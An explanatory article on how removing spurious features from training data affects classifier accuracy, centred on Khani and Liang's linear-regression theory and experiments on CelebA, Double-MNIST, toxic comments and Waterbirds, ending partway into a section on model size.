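# Effects of removing spurious features from training data on model accuracy

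## What removing a spurious feature means and how its effect is measured

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It learns to use whatever properties of the input help predict the label, including some that have nothing to do with what the label means. A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data, but whose association with the label can change in other data. Researchers have tried for years to remove such features, hoping for models that still work when circumstances change, but accuracy has risen in some experiments and fallen in others. The disagreement between these results is only partly real, because "spurious", "remove" and "accuracy" each have several meanings.

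Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the usual example, a dataset named Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The task is to tell water birds, such as gulls and pelicans, from land birds. In the training set, 95% of the water birds appear on water and 95% of the land birds on land; the rest have the opposite background. The bird's shape is a core feature, meaning that the task defines it as relevant to the label. The background is a spurious feature whether or not a model uses it, and it is also called a shortcut if a trained model relies on it. Each combination of label and background forms a group, which gives four groups. The smallest, water birds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

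A distribution shift is a difference between the source of the training data and the source of the test data. It may change only how often each label occurs, for example when a test set contains more gulls. It may also change what examples of a label look like, for example when the gulls stand in car parks. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls this second kind of change a mechanism shift, and it makes a previously helpful background misleading.

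### What "spurious" means

Statisticians call a correlation between two variables spurious when it arises by chance or from a common cause, rather than from one variable causing the other. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both, so the range of the tide reliably predicts how bright the night will be, even though changing the tide would not change the brightness.

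Much of machine learning instead calls a correlation spurious when it is unstable. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use the term for correlations they do not expect to hold in the future as they did in the past. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses it for any correlation between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. Under this definition, which features are spurious can change with the task even if the data stay the same. For example, if the task is to identify a bird's habitat rather than its kind, the background becomes the relevant feature and the bird becomes the spurious one.

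When Bell and Wang went through 287 machine-learning papers on the subject, they found 126 that appealed to a failure to generalise and 104 that appealed to irrelevance. Only 12 used a causal definition. (A paper could count under several headings, and some appealed to social harm or to a difference from human judgement.)

Water behind a water bird is spurious on all of these readings, so the example is convenient but a little misleading. In harder cases, a feature is spurious on some readings and not others, and the choice of reading determines what removal can achieve. Given plenty of data, removing a feature improves accuracy only where the feature's association with the label weakens or reverses. For a feature that is merely non-causal, like the tide, that may never happen, and removal can then only reduce accuracy. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, acknowledges that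 spurious features are not always harmful, since people use context too. It counts a feature as harmful when it triggers the prediction without the object present. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) leaves the analyst to judge, for each problem, whether a dependence is spurious.

### Four operations that go by the name of removal

The most literal way to remove a spurious feature is to delete or mask it in the input, so that the model has no access to it during training or afterwards. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) mentions deleting identity terms such as "gay" from online comments before a model scores them for toxicity, and removing the background from photographs.

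A researcher can also delete examples until the correlation weakens. The remaining photographs keep their backgrounds, but water no longer predicts the kind of bird. This can discard most of the data. Cutting all four Waterbirds groups to the size of the smallest would leave 224 of 4,795 images. Editing or randomising the feature breaks the correlation without discarding any examples. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes methods that paste objects onto arbitrary backgrounds and others that paint over tell-tale marks in medical images. However, the researcher has to know what to edit, and the edited images may not resemble any that the model will be used on.

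The remaining operation, erasure, works inside the model and leaves the data unchanged. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the label from that list. Erasure alters the list so that nothing can recover the spurious feature from it. For instance, the method in *Let Samples Speak* (2025) shifts and rescales each number so that an example lands near an estimated class average with the spurious correlation removed. In the paper's idealised derivation, the multiplier on the number representing the spurious feature goes to zero, and the number representing the core feature stays the same. This result depends on the two features being represented by separate numbers.

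Masking and erasure take information away from the learner. Deleting examples and randomising keep the feature available to the learner but make it useless for prediction, although a model may still respond to it. An accuracy loss after "removal" can therefore come from missing information, missing examples or damaged inputs, and comparing scores alone will not separate these causes. Khani and Liang set up the cleanest comparison, between a full model trained on the core and spurious features and a core model, which is the same learner trained without the spurious feature.

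### Which accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of correct predictions over a whole test set. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a common image network, on Waterbirds with the standard method, which minimises average training loss without correcting for groups. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The difficult groups are small, so errors in them barely lower the average. A model that got every water bird on land wrong would lose only about 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

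The average also depends on how the groups are weighted. The Waterbirds test set has each kind of bird equally often on water and on land, but Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. A plain average over the same test images would be lower for a model that relies on the background. These figures are from 2019, but *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still describes reliance on spurious features as common across benchmarks, with high average accuracy alongside unacceptably low accuracy for some subgroups.

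Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy a model can have on any mixture of the groups, because the least favourable mixture consists entirely of the worst group. Accuracy can fall below this level if the data within a group changes. When researchers changed the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority groups in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most of the methods they compared. Worst-group accuracy also can't be computed when the correlation is perfect, because the groups that break it have no examples. The definition of spurious correlation by Ye, Zheng and colleagues in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) excludes such cases, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticises it for this.

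Robust accuracy is stricter. It is the share of examples that a model still classifies correctly under the least favourable value of the spurious feature. Khani and Liang define the corresponding error, for a model M with core features z, spurious feature s, label y and loss ℓ, as

RobustError(M) = E[ max over s′ of ℓ(y, M(z, s′)) ]

where s′ runs through every value that the spurious feature can take and E is the average over test examples. A water bird counts as correct only if the model gets it right on water and on land. A core model does not use s, so its robust accuracy equals its average accuracy.

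All these numbers depend on where the test data come from. In-distribution test data come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution test data come from a different one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the difference with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when position no longer predicted shape, because it had learned position. No in-distribution test could have exposed this, since a rule based on shape, one based on position and one based on the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) would all have passed.

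### A worked example

Suppose half of a set of images show water birds and half show land birds. The core feature, a rough reading of the bird's shape, agrees with the label 80% of the time for both kinds of bird. The background agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the two features' errors are independent given the label. Both features are then right in 72% of images (0.8 × 0.9), only the background in 18%, only the shape in 8%, and neither in 2%. Because the background is right more often when the two conflict, the best predictor always follows it and is 90% accurate. With the background removed, the best possible accuracy is 80%.

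If the background's agreement with the label falls to 10% at test time, the full model still follows the background and scores 10%, while the core model stays at 80%. The full model's accuracy always equals the background's agreement with the label, so the two models are equally accurate at 80% agreement, and removing the background improves accuracy only when agreement is lower than that. If the model's users meet a mixture of the original and reversed settings, agreement drops below 80% when more than one case in eight comes from the reversed setting.

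| Measure | Full model | Core model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, in-distribution (90% agreement) | 90% | 80% |
| Average accuracy, out-of-distribution (10% agreement) | 10% | 80% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy | 0% | 80% |

The zeros arise because the full model misclassifies every bird on the wrong background, and changing the background can turn any of its correct answers into a wrong one. Removal appears to hurt the model in the first row and greatly improve it in the third, so reporting either row alone would be misleading.

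Arjovsky and colleagues measured something close to this. They labelled images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was below five, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They coloured the digits red or green so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. A network trained in the standard way scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.5% on the training sets and 73.0% on the test set. Colour alone would have given 10% on the test set, so the first network must have used shape to some extent.

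More recent models show a similar trade-off. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on data with a growing share of cases built around spurious correlations. Accuracy rose on types of spurious correlation absent from the fine-tuning data but fell on ordinary images. The comparison is loose because the fine-tuning added examples rather than removing a feature. But *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) also states that methods that balance groups or smooth out the spurious feature often lower in-distribution performance.

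### Two explanations known before 2020

In the worked example the loss of ten points has an obvious cause. The shape is an unreliable guide, and the background supplies information that the shape lacks. This is the noisy-core explanation: if the core features are noisy or incomplete, even the best possible predictor needs the spurious feature. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, worked it out for linear regression. Suppose that a student's knowledge determines a final score, and that the model has only an exam result, which is knowledge plus random error. The fitted slope is then the true slope multiplied by

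variance of knowledge / (variance of knowledge + variance of error)

If the error varies as much as the knowledge does, the slope halves, and predictions shrink toward the average student. If two groups of students have different averages, group membership improves the prediction because each student's prediction should shrink toward their own group's average. This works even if membership has no causal effect. The model's reliance on membership grows with the noise, and even infinite data would not eliminate this reliance. A missing core feature is the extreme case, equivalent to a feature with infinite noise. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, found a related effect in prediction functions that designers keep simple to make them interpretable. The simplicity turns a group's disadvantage into bias against that group.

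The noisy-core explanation cannot apply when the core feature fully determines the label. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define core features so that two inputs share the feature's value exactly when they share a label. Waterbirds nearly meets this definition, since the species determines the label and the whole bird is in the picture. An ideal learner would therefore lose almost no accuracy on Waterbirds if the background were removed.

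The other early explanation for the loss of accuracy is that removal damages the core features. A Stanford AI Lab blog post gives the example of a photograph in which removing the signs of a person's gender also damages the image of the weights and bar that identify the sport. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019), Zhao and Gordon proved a lower bound on the error that results from removing group information from a representation when the label is more common in one group than in another. But Khani and Liang showed in 2020 that accuracy can fall even when the core features determine the label exactly and removal leaves them intact. They traced that loss to inductive bias, which determines which solution a learner picks among those that fit the training data equally well.

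## Lipstick and earrings: an accuracy loss caused by limited data

Khani and Liang (ACM FAccT, 2021) traced an accuracy loss to inductive bias. The loss arises when a model has more features than training examples. Many settings of its weights then fit the training data perfectly but give different predictions on new examples, and removing a spurious feature can change which setting the learner picks. Khani and Liang proved this for linear regression, then trained small models on photographs, handwritten digits and online comments. The models trained on photographs predicted whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether the same person was wearing earrings.

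### Why a learner uses a redundant feature

The theory rules out both of the older explanations from the start. Each example has d core features, which form a list of numbers z. One fixed set of weights, θ*, turns them into the label, and another, β*, turns them into the spurious feature:

y = θ*·z and s = β*·z

The dot means multiplying each core feature by its weight and adding up the results. There is no noise, so z determines y exactly and s adds no further information about y. Withholding s also does not change z. The learner is not given θ* or β* and has to estimate its weights from n training examples, where n is smaller than d.

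The core model puts weights on z only, while the full model also puts a weight w on s. With so few examples, infinitely many choices of weights fit the training data, and Khani and Liang assume that each model ends up with the minimum-norm solution, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. This assumption is plausible because gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of reducing training error, reaches this solution in a linear model whose weights all start at zero (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*). Khani and Liang cite work suggesting that deep networks have a similar tendency.

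Suppose that there are three core features, with θ* = [2, 2, 2] and β* = [1, 2, −2], and a single training example, z = [1, 0, 0]. Its label is 2 and its spurious feature s is 1. The core model has to give z1 a weight of 2 to fit the label. It gives z2 and z3 zero weight, because any weight there would increase the sum of squares without improving the fit. Its weights are therefore [2, 0, 0], with a sum of squares of 4. The full model uses s because giving z1 and s a weight of 1 each also predicts 2, but with a sum of squares of only 2.

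The general formula needs one more symbol. Let Π be the projection onto the directions that the training examples span. Applied to a list of weights, it keeps the part that the training data determine and sets the rest to zero. In the example, it keeps the first weight and deletes the other two. The core model learns Πθ*. The full model gives the core features the weights Πθ* − ŵΠβ* and gives s the weight

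ŵ = (θ*·Πβ*) / (1 + β*·Πβ*)

The numerator measures how much θ* and β* agree in the directions the training data cover. In the example, it is 2 and the denominator is 1 + 1, so ŵ is 1. The full model ignores s only if the numerator is zero.

### Who gains and who loses

Since s is a weighted sum of the core features, the full model is equivalent to a model that uses only the core features. In the example, a weight of 1 on s contributes [1, 2, −2], and adding the direct weights [1, 0, 0] gives [2, 2, −2]. The true weights are [2, 2, 2], and the core model has [2, 0, 0]. The full model therefore happens to have the correct weight on z2, even though z2 did not vary in the training data, but its weight on z3 is further from the true value than the core model's.

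| Test example z | True label | Core model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1, 0] | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| [0, 0, 1] | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| [0, 1, 1] | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| [0, 1, −1] | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Removing s hurts groups whose members differ mainly in z2 and helps groups whose members differ mainly in z3. The text of the paper states this the wrong way round, and so does the Stanford AI Lab post. The condition printed in the paper for this example is also wrong, but the correct one is easy to derive. On a test example, the core model is off by 2z2 + 2z3 and the full model by 4z3. Write Σ22 for the average of z2² over the test group, Σ33 for the average of z3², and Σ23 for the average of z2 times z3. The mean squared errors are then

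core model: 4Σ22 + 8Σ23 + 4Σ33

full model: 16Σ33

Removal helps when the core model's error is the smaller one. Subtracting 4Σ33 from both sides and dividing by 4 gives

Σ22 + 2Σ23 < 3Σ33

The paper instead gives 3Σ22 + 2Σ23 ≤ Σ33, and the difference matters in ordinary cases. For example, if z2 and z3 vary independently and by the same amount, with Σ22 = Σ33 = 1 and Σ23 = 0, removing s reduces the error from 16 to 8, but the paper's condition implies that removal does not help.

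The mistake is confined to the worked example. The general result, Proposition 1, is correct. Let u = (I − Π)θ* and v = (I − Π)β* be the parts of the two weight lists that the training data leave open, and let Σ be the matrix of average products of the core features in the test group. The core model misses the label by u·z and the full model by (u − ŵv)·z. Squaring and averaging both, then subtracting, gives

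full model's error − core model's error = ŵ²(v·Σv) − 2ŵ(u·Σv)

Removing s increases the error exactly when this difference is negative. That requires ŵ and u·Σv to have the same sign, and

|ŵ| < 2|u·Σv| / (v·Σv)

For any test group, the weight on s that gives the lowest error is r = (u·Σv) / (v·Σv). The full model uses ŵ, estimated from the training data, and the core model in effect uses zero, so removing s increases error when ŵ is closer to r than zero is. In the example, ŵ is 1. For a group that varies only along z2, r is also 1, so the full model makes no error. For a group that varies only along z3, r is −1, so a weight of zero is better. The full model extends the agreement between s and y from the directions seen in training to unseen ones, and removing s increases error where that agreement continues.

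Once the training examples cover every direction, u and v are both zero, so both models predict perfectly and removing s does not reduce ordinary accuracy. This is why the loss is caused by limited data. But the full model still uses s, so changes to s can still make its predictions wrong. In the example, training on three examples that covered all three directions would still leave a weight of 0.2 on s, because spreading the weight across s and the other features still reduces the sum of squares.

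### Disjoint features and balanced data

Khani and Liang proved that removing the spurious feature s can increase error even when the label and s depend on different core features. If there are at least four core features and β* is not a multiple of θ*, they can construct a training set and two test sets such that removing s increases the error on one test set and decreases it on the other. When β* is a multiple of θ*, the full model is never worse.

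Suppose y = z1 + z3 and s = z2 + z4, so no core feature contributes to both. The only training example is [1, 1, 0, 0], where y and s are both 1. The core model learns a weight of 1/2 on each of z1 and z2, while the full model learns a weight of 1/3 on each of z1, z2 and s. On the test example [0, 0, 1, 1], the label is 1. The core model predicts 0 and the full model predicts 1/3, so removing s makes the prediction worse. On [0, 0, 1, −1], the label is still 1 but s is −1. The core model still predicts 0 but the full model predicts −1/3, so removing s makes the prediction better. Because z1 and z2 occurred together in training, one example is not enough to determine which of them produced the label.

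Disjointness does ensure that removing s never increases the error if the test data also vary equally and independently in all directions, so that Σ is the identity matrix. This is because disjoint weight lists have no overall overlap (θ*·β* = 0), so any positive overlap in the seen directions must be offset by an equal negative overlap in the unseen ones. The full model's extrapolation therefore has the wrong sign on average. Real images and texts are far from meeting this condition, since their features vary by very different amounts and tend to vary together.

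Balancing the dataset is another popular safeguard. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues proposed adding comments until each identity term appeared equally often in toxic and harmless ones. Khani and Liang proved that no property of s and y alone, including balance, can determine whether removal helps, again except when y is a multiple of s. In their example, θ* is [1, 0, 1, 0] and β* is [1, 1, −1, −1]. The training examples [1, 0, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0, 0] have labels 1 and 0, and s is 1 for both, so s does not help predict the label. The full model still gives s a weight of 1/3. The test examples [0, 2, 1, 0] and [0, 2, 0, 1] also have labels 1 and 0, and s is again 1 for both. The core model predicts 0 for both, with a mean squared error of 0.5, while the full model predicts −1/3 for both, with an error of about 0.94.

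Small changes reverse this result. With β* = [1, 1, 1, 1] and test points [0, 0, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 0, 0], the full model's error is about 0.22 while the core model's stays at 0.5, even though the values of s and y are the same as before in both training and testing. A feature that always equals 1 is an extreme case, since it only adds a constant to every prediction, but the proof covers nearly all combinations of values. Which model is more accurate depends on how the other features vary, and a count of labels against spurious features doesn't show this.

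### Edited features and several features at once

Robust error, which counts each test example at its least favourable value of s, is the only measure on which the core model never does worse than the full model. Setting s to (Πβ*)·z always makes the full model's prediction the same as the core model's. (The printed proof has I − Π in place of Π.) In the example with [2, 2, −2], the test input [0, 1, 0] naturally has s = 2 and the full model correctly predicts 2, but setting s to 0 makes it predict 0, as the core model does. The least favourable value of s gives an error at least as large as this value does, so the full model's robust error is at least as high as the core model's.

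This holds for any training data and any test group, but it concerns only changes to s alone. In the theory, s is a function of z, so s never changes by itself in natural data. Robust error therefore measures the effect of editing the feature or recording it wrongly. It does not measure how well the models perform on a new population, where Proposition 1 applies and either model can have the lower error.

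Removing one of several spurious features has another side effect. Khani and Liang again use θ* = [2, 2, 2] and the training example [1, 0, 0], now with two spurious features, s1 and s2, whose weights are [1, −3, 0] and [1, 0, −3]. Both features equal 1 in training. The full model divides the label of 2 equally among z1, s1 and s2.

| Spurious features kept | Weight on s1 | Equivalent weights on z |
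|---|---|---|
| s1 and s2 | 2/3 | [2, −2, −2] |
| s1 only | 1 | [2, −3, 0] |
| none | 0 | [2, 0, 0] |

When s2 is removed, the model relies more on the remaining features, and the weight on s1 rises from 2/3 to 1. This makes the model more sensitive to edits of s1. It also makes the model worse for groups that vary along z2, where the true weight is 2 and the model's implied weight moves from −2 to −3. For one unit of variation along z2, the squared error rises from 16 to 25 when s2 is removed, then falls to 4 when s1 is removed as well, so removing only s2 is worse for these groups than removing neither feature. The effect depends on the two spurious features pointing the same way in the training data. If they don't overlap there, removing one leaves the weight on the other unchanged. Later evidence is consistent with this. In an experiment with four shortcuts in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026),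 worst-group accuracy stayed low until the intervention covered all four.

### Celebrities, digits and comments

Khani and Liang then looked for the same effects in classifiers, where none of the theory's assumptions strictly hold. They ran each experiment 50 times and averaged the results.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. People in the photographs who wear earrings are almost five times as likely to wear lipstick as not, and people without earrings are almost twice as likely not to wear it as to wear it. The researchers trained a two-layer neural network with 128 hidden units on 1,000 labelled photographs and tested it on 10,000. The full model received the pixels and an extra input recording whether the person wore earrings, while the core model received only the pixels. The last column of the table shows a core model with robust self-training,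 the remedy explained below.

| Group | Share of test set | Full model | Core model | Full model, robust | Core model with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 66.7% | 83.2% |
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 58.7% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 33.3% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 79.6% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 76.4% | 85.2% |

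Average accuracy fell by only one point, but it changed much more within some groups. It rose by almost 26 points for people who wore only earrings and fell by almost 11 for people who wore both lipstick and earrings. Weighted by size, the two groups that fit the stereotype lowered the average by about 3.5 points, and the two that break it raised the average by about 2.5. Whether the average rises or falls therefore depends on how common each group is. If all four groups were equally large, the same figures would give the full model 73.3% and the core model 77.6%, and removal would look like a clear improvement.

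The robust column shows that the full model relied heavily on the earrings input. Changing that input to its least favourable value lowered the model's accuracy from 83.5% to 66.7%, far below the core model's 82.5%. Accuracy did not fall for the two groups that break the stereotype, because their true value was already the least favourable one.

Khani and Liang also gave the network hair colour as a second extra input, to test the prediction about several features. Removing hair colour lowered robust accuracy against changes to the earrings input from 68.5% to 66.7%, and accuracy for the earrings-only group from 37.0% to 33.3%. Both drops are in the predicted direction but much smaller than the effect of removing the earrings input.

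Each Double-MNIST image shows two handwritten digits side by side. The left digit was the label to predict, and the right digit matched it in 90% of images. The spurious feature was the label of the right digit, again given as an extra input. The left digit is fully visible and shares no parts with the right one, so this is a practical case of disjoint features. A network of the same size, trained on 1,000 labelled images, still lost accuracy without the extra input, falling from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% where the digits matched and rose from 53.4% to 64.1% where they differed. The full model's robust accuracy was only 47.3%.

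The third dataset consists of Wikipedia comments that human raters labelled as toxic or not. The researchers selected about 11,000 comments containing at least one of 17 identity terms, such as "gay", "black" and "young". They trained a logistic regression on word frequencies, using 500 labelled comments. For the core model, they replaced each identity term with a placeholder. Accuracy dropped from 90.1% to 89.0%. The full model's robust accuracy was 74.9%.

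Accuracy differences between identity groups shrank. The largest gap between any two terms fell from 20.5 points to 1.8 among harmless comments, and from 70.1 points to 28.4 among toxic ones. The largest changes were for the word "gay": the core model was 19 points more accurate on harmless comments containing it, but 40 points less accurate on toxic ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how harmful a missed insult is compared with a wrongly flagged comment, which accuracy does not measure.

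### Recovering the accuracy with unlabelled data

If the loss comes from a change in what the model assumes about unseen directions, it should be possible to keep the full model's assumptions and still drop the feature. Khani and Liang did this with robust self-training, which works as follows:

1. Train the full model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled examples. These machine-made labels are called pseudo-labels.
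3. Train a new model, without s, on the real labels and the pseudo-labels together.

In the linear theory, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the full model. In the first example, it learns [2, 2, −2] and does not need s as an input. The method requires more unlabelled examples than there are core features, and each example must include s so that the full model can label it. The core features must also contain enough information to reconstruct s, as they do by definition in the theory.

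The technique came from research on a different kind of robustness. Adversarial training adds slightly altered copies of the training examples, chosen to fool the model, and it often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) also traced this loss to minimum-norm solutions. For example, suppose the true weights on two features are 1 and 0, and neither feature varies in the original data. The standard learner gives both a weight of zero. If a correctly labelled example is added in which both features equal 1, the minimum-norm solution fits its label of 1 by giving each feature a weight of 1/2. This halves the error on the first weight but creates an error on the second. The added example makes the model worse if the second feature's variance in the test data is more than three times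 the first's. The loss occurs even though the added example is correct, because one example is too little data to determine both weights.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training avoids this loss in noiseless linear regression, regardless of which perfectly fitting model supplies the pseudo-labels. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, adversarial training cut ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images raised it to 91.8% and raised accuracy on adversarial inputs from 45.8% to 58.5%. Self-training therefore also helped a large network, but it did not eliminate the loss as it does in the linear case.

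Khani and Liang's results were similar. Self-training recovered 0.7 points of the one-point loss on CelebA, giving 83.2% accuracy, and all of the loss on Double-MNIST. On the toxic comments it recovered only about half, reaching 89.6%. They found that part of the loss on these comments occurred because the identity term sometimes carries information about the label that the rest of the comment lacks. Some comments are toxic about one identity but not another, and some labels looked biased, such as a toxic label for the phrase "username is gay". This is the noisy-core explanation, and more unlabelled data would not recover this part of the loss.

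The CelebA result also departs from the theory in a welcome way. A model that reproduces the full model's predictions should have the same weaknesses, including 33.3% accuracy for people who wear only earrings, but the self-trained model scored 58.7% for them, about the same as the core model. One possible reason is that a small network cannot reliably detect earrings in the images, so it learns the general pattern of the pseudo-labels but not their dependence on earrings. The full model's weaknesses were more visible on Double-MNIST, where the self-trained model's accuracy on mismatched digits was 56.7%, closer to the full model's 53.4% than to the core model's 64.1%. Anyone using the method to help a minority group should check accuracy for that group separately.

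*In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, including Khani and Liang, 2020) extended the idea to cases where the extra feature makes the model less accurate in new places. One task was to identify land cover from satellite measurements, with climate data as the extra feature, training outside Africa and testing inside it. Adding the climate data raised in-distribution accuracy from 75.9% to 76.6% but lowered accuracy in Africa from 58.3% to 54.8%. The researchers then trained a second model without climate data as an input. They first trained it to predict the climate data from the satellite measurements, using unlabelled examples from Africa as well, and then trained it on pseudo-labels from the model with climate data. It reached 77.4% in-distribution and 61.5% in Africa, higher than both earlier models in each setting.

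Extra features did not always lower accuracy out of distribution. When Xie and colleagues predicted gender in CelebA, adding seven attributes raised accuracy from 90.5% to 92.4% in-distribution and from 72.6% to 77.4% on people wearing hats, the out-of-distribution test set. In their theory, unlike Khani and Liang's, the extra feature contains information about the label that the ordinary input lacks. The results are better evidence that pseudo-labelling remedies the accuracy loss than that limited data causes it.

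### How far the result reaches

The experiments were deliberately small, using only 500 to 1,000 labelled examples and models far simpler than current image and language models: a network with 128 hidden units and a logistic regression. The Double-MNIST network reached 92.7% accuracy with 1,000 training images and 98.3% with 50,000. Khani and Liang showed that the gap between the full and core models shrinks on this dataset as the training set grows. This is good evidence for their explanation, because a loss due to noisy core features would not disappear with more data. The loss may therefore be negligible where labels are plentiful. Khani's thesis, *Causes, measurement, and mitigation of loss discrepancy* (2021), also treats feature noise and inductive bias as separate causes of unequal errors between groups.

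In two of the three experiments, removing the spurious feature meant only withholding it as a separate input. The core model for CelebA did not receive the earrings input, but the earrings were still visible in the photographs, and the right-hand digit was still visible in the Double-MNIST images. The core model on Double-MNIST was about 31 points less accurate on mismatched digits than on matched ones, so it probably still relied on the right-hand digit. Its robust accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy only because the test changed the extra input and not the image. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about the effect of editing the earrings out of the photographs.

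The size of the effect also depends on how the spurious feature is scaled. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, the researchers tuned a multiplier for the earrings input. Minimum-norm solutions are sensitive to such scaling because a feature recorded in larger numbers needs a smaller weight. In the first worked example, doubling the scale of s changes the full model's equivalent weights from [2, 2, −2] to [2, 3.2, −3.2], although s contains the same information. The 17-point drop in robust accuracy on CelebA therefore depends partly on how the input was scaled.

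Later theory has mostly confirmed the role of limited data. Bombari and Mondelli studied linear regression in which the label depends only on the core features and the spurious features are correlated with them. To measure reliance on the spurious features, they replaced an example's core features with unrelated ones, as if pasting a truck onto the background of a boat, and computed how strongly the output still varied with the original label. With more examples than features and no penalty on large weights, the expected reliance was zero. (Unlike in Khani and Liang's setup, the core features do not fully determine the spurious ones, so there is no redundant feature across which the model could spread weight.) A small penalty on squared weights lowered the in-distribution error and increased the reliance. With enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest error lies in the range where reliance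 still rises with the penalty.

They then showed that an overparameterised model behaves as if it had such a penalty even without one. Their proof concerns networks with a fixed random first layer, and the strength of the hidden penalty is proportional to the number of input features divided by the number of training examples. This fits the shrinking gap on Double-MNIST. It also suggests that reliance on spurious features, which lowers accuracy out of distribution, is part of what makes these models accurate in-distribution, so we should expect removing it to lose some accuracy.

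The linear theory probably understates how strongly larger networks are biased towards shortcuts. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that this bias was stronger in nonlinear models than in linear ones, and stronger in deeper models. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proved that a nonlinear network trained by a standard form of gradient descent is biased towards the shortcut, and *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) connected the minimum-norm argument to model size. These results don't settle whether removing a feature lowers a large network's accuracy, because a model can rely heavily on a feature that doesn't improve its accuracy.

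The main qualification is that a classifier can rely on a spurious feature even without "fewer examples than features". For classifiers, the counterpart of the minimum-norm solution is the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that still put every training example on the correct side by a fixed distance. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) proved that such a classifier must use the spurious feature when the examples that contradict it are few enough to fit with small weights. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that this can happen even when examples outnumber features and one core feature predicts the label perfectly.

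Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier with 300 input features on 1,000 examples. One feature equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times larger, and the rest were noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training, but its accuracy fell below 40% on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had classified most examples using the shortcut, which needed only a small weight because it was so large, and had used the noise features to memorise the exceptions. Puli and colleagues proved that, in this setting, a classifier that places all training examples at the same distance from the boundary would use only the perfect feature. They designed loss functions that encourage equal distances, and these reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks without any labels for the shortcut.

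## Bird and face photographs: how model size changes reliance on spurious features

Larger models have more of the spare capacity needed to memorise exceptions to a spurious correlation. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested image classifiers of increasing size on groups that break such a correlation. The larger models made fewer errors on average but many more on the worst group, the one with the highest error rate, even though training gave that group extra weight. When the researchers removed the spurious feature in a simulation, larger models also performed best on the worst group.

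### Two tasks and a weighted loss

The first task was Waterbirds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as water birds, and all other species count as land birds. The land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forest, and the water backgrounds are ocean or natural lake. Sagawa and colleagues published scripts that change the backgrounds and the group sizes. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 1,199 images for validation and 5,794 for testing. The test set has an equal mix of backgrounds because, with the training proportions, it would contain only about 68 water birds on land, too few for a precise error rate.

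The wrong background raised a standard model's error for both kinds of bird. The conference slides for *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* report that the model misclassified 0.4% of land birds on land and 21% on water, and 5% of water birds on water and 40% on land.

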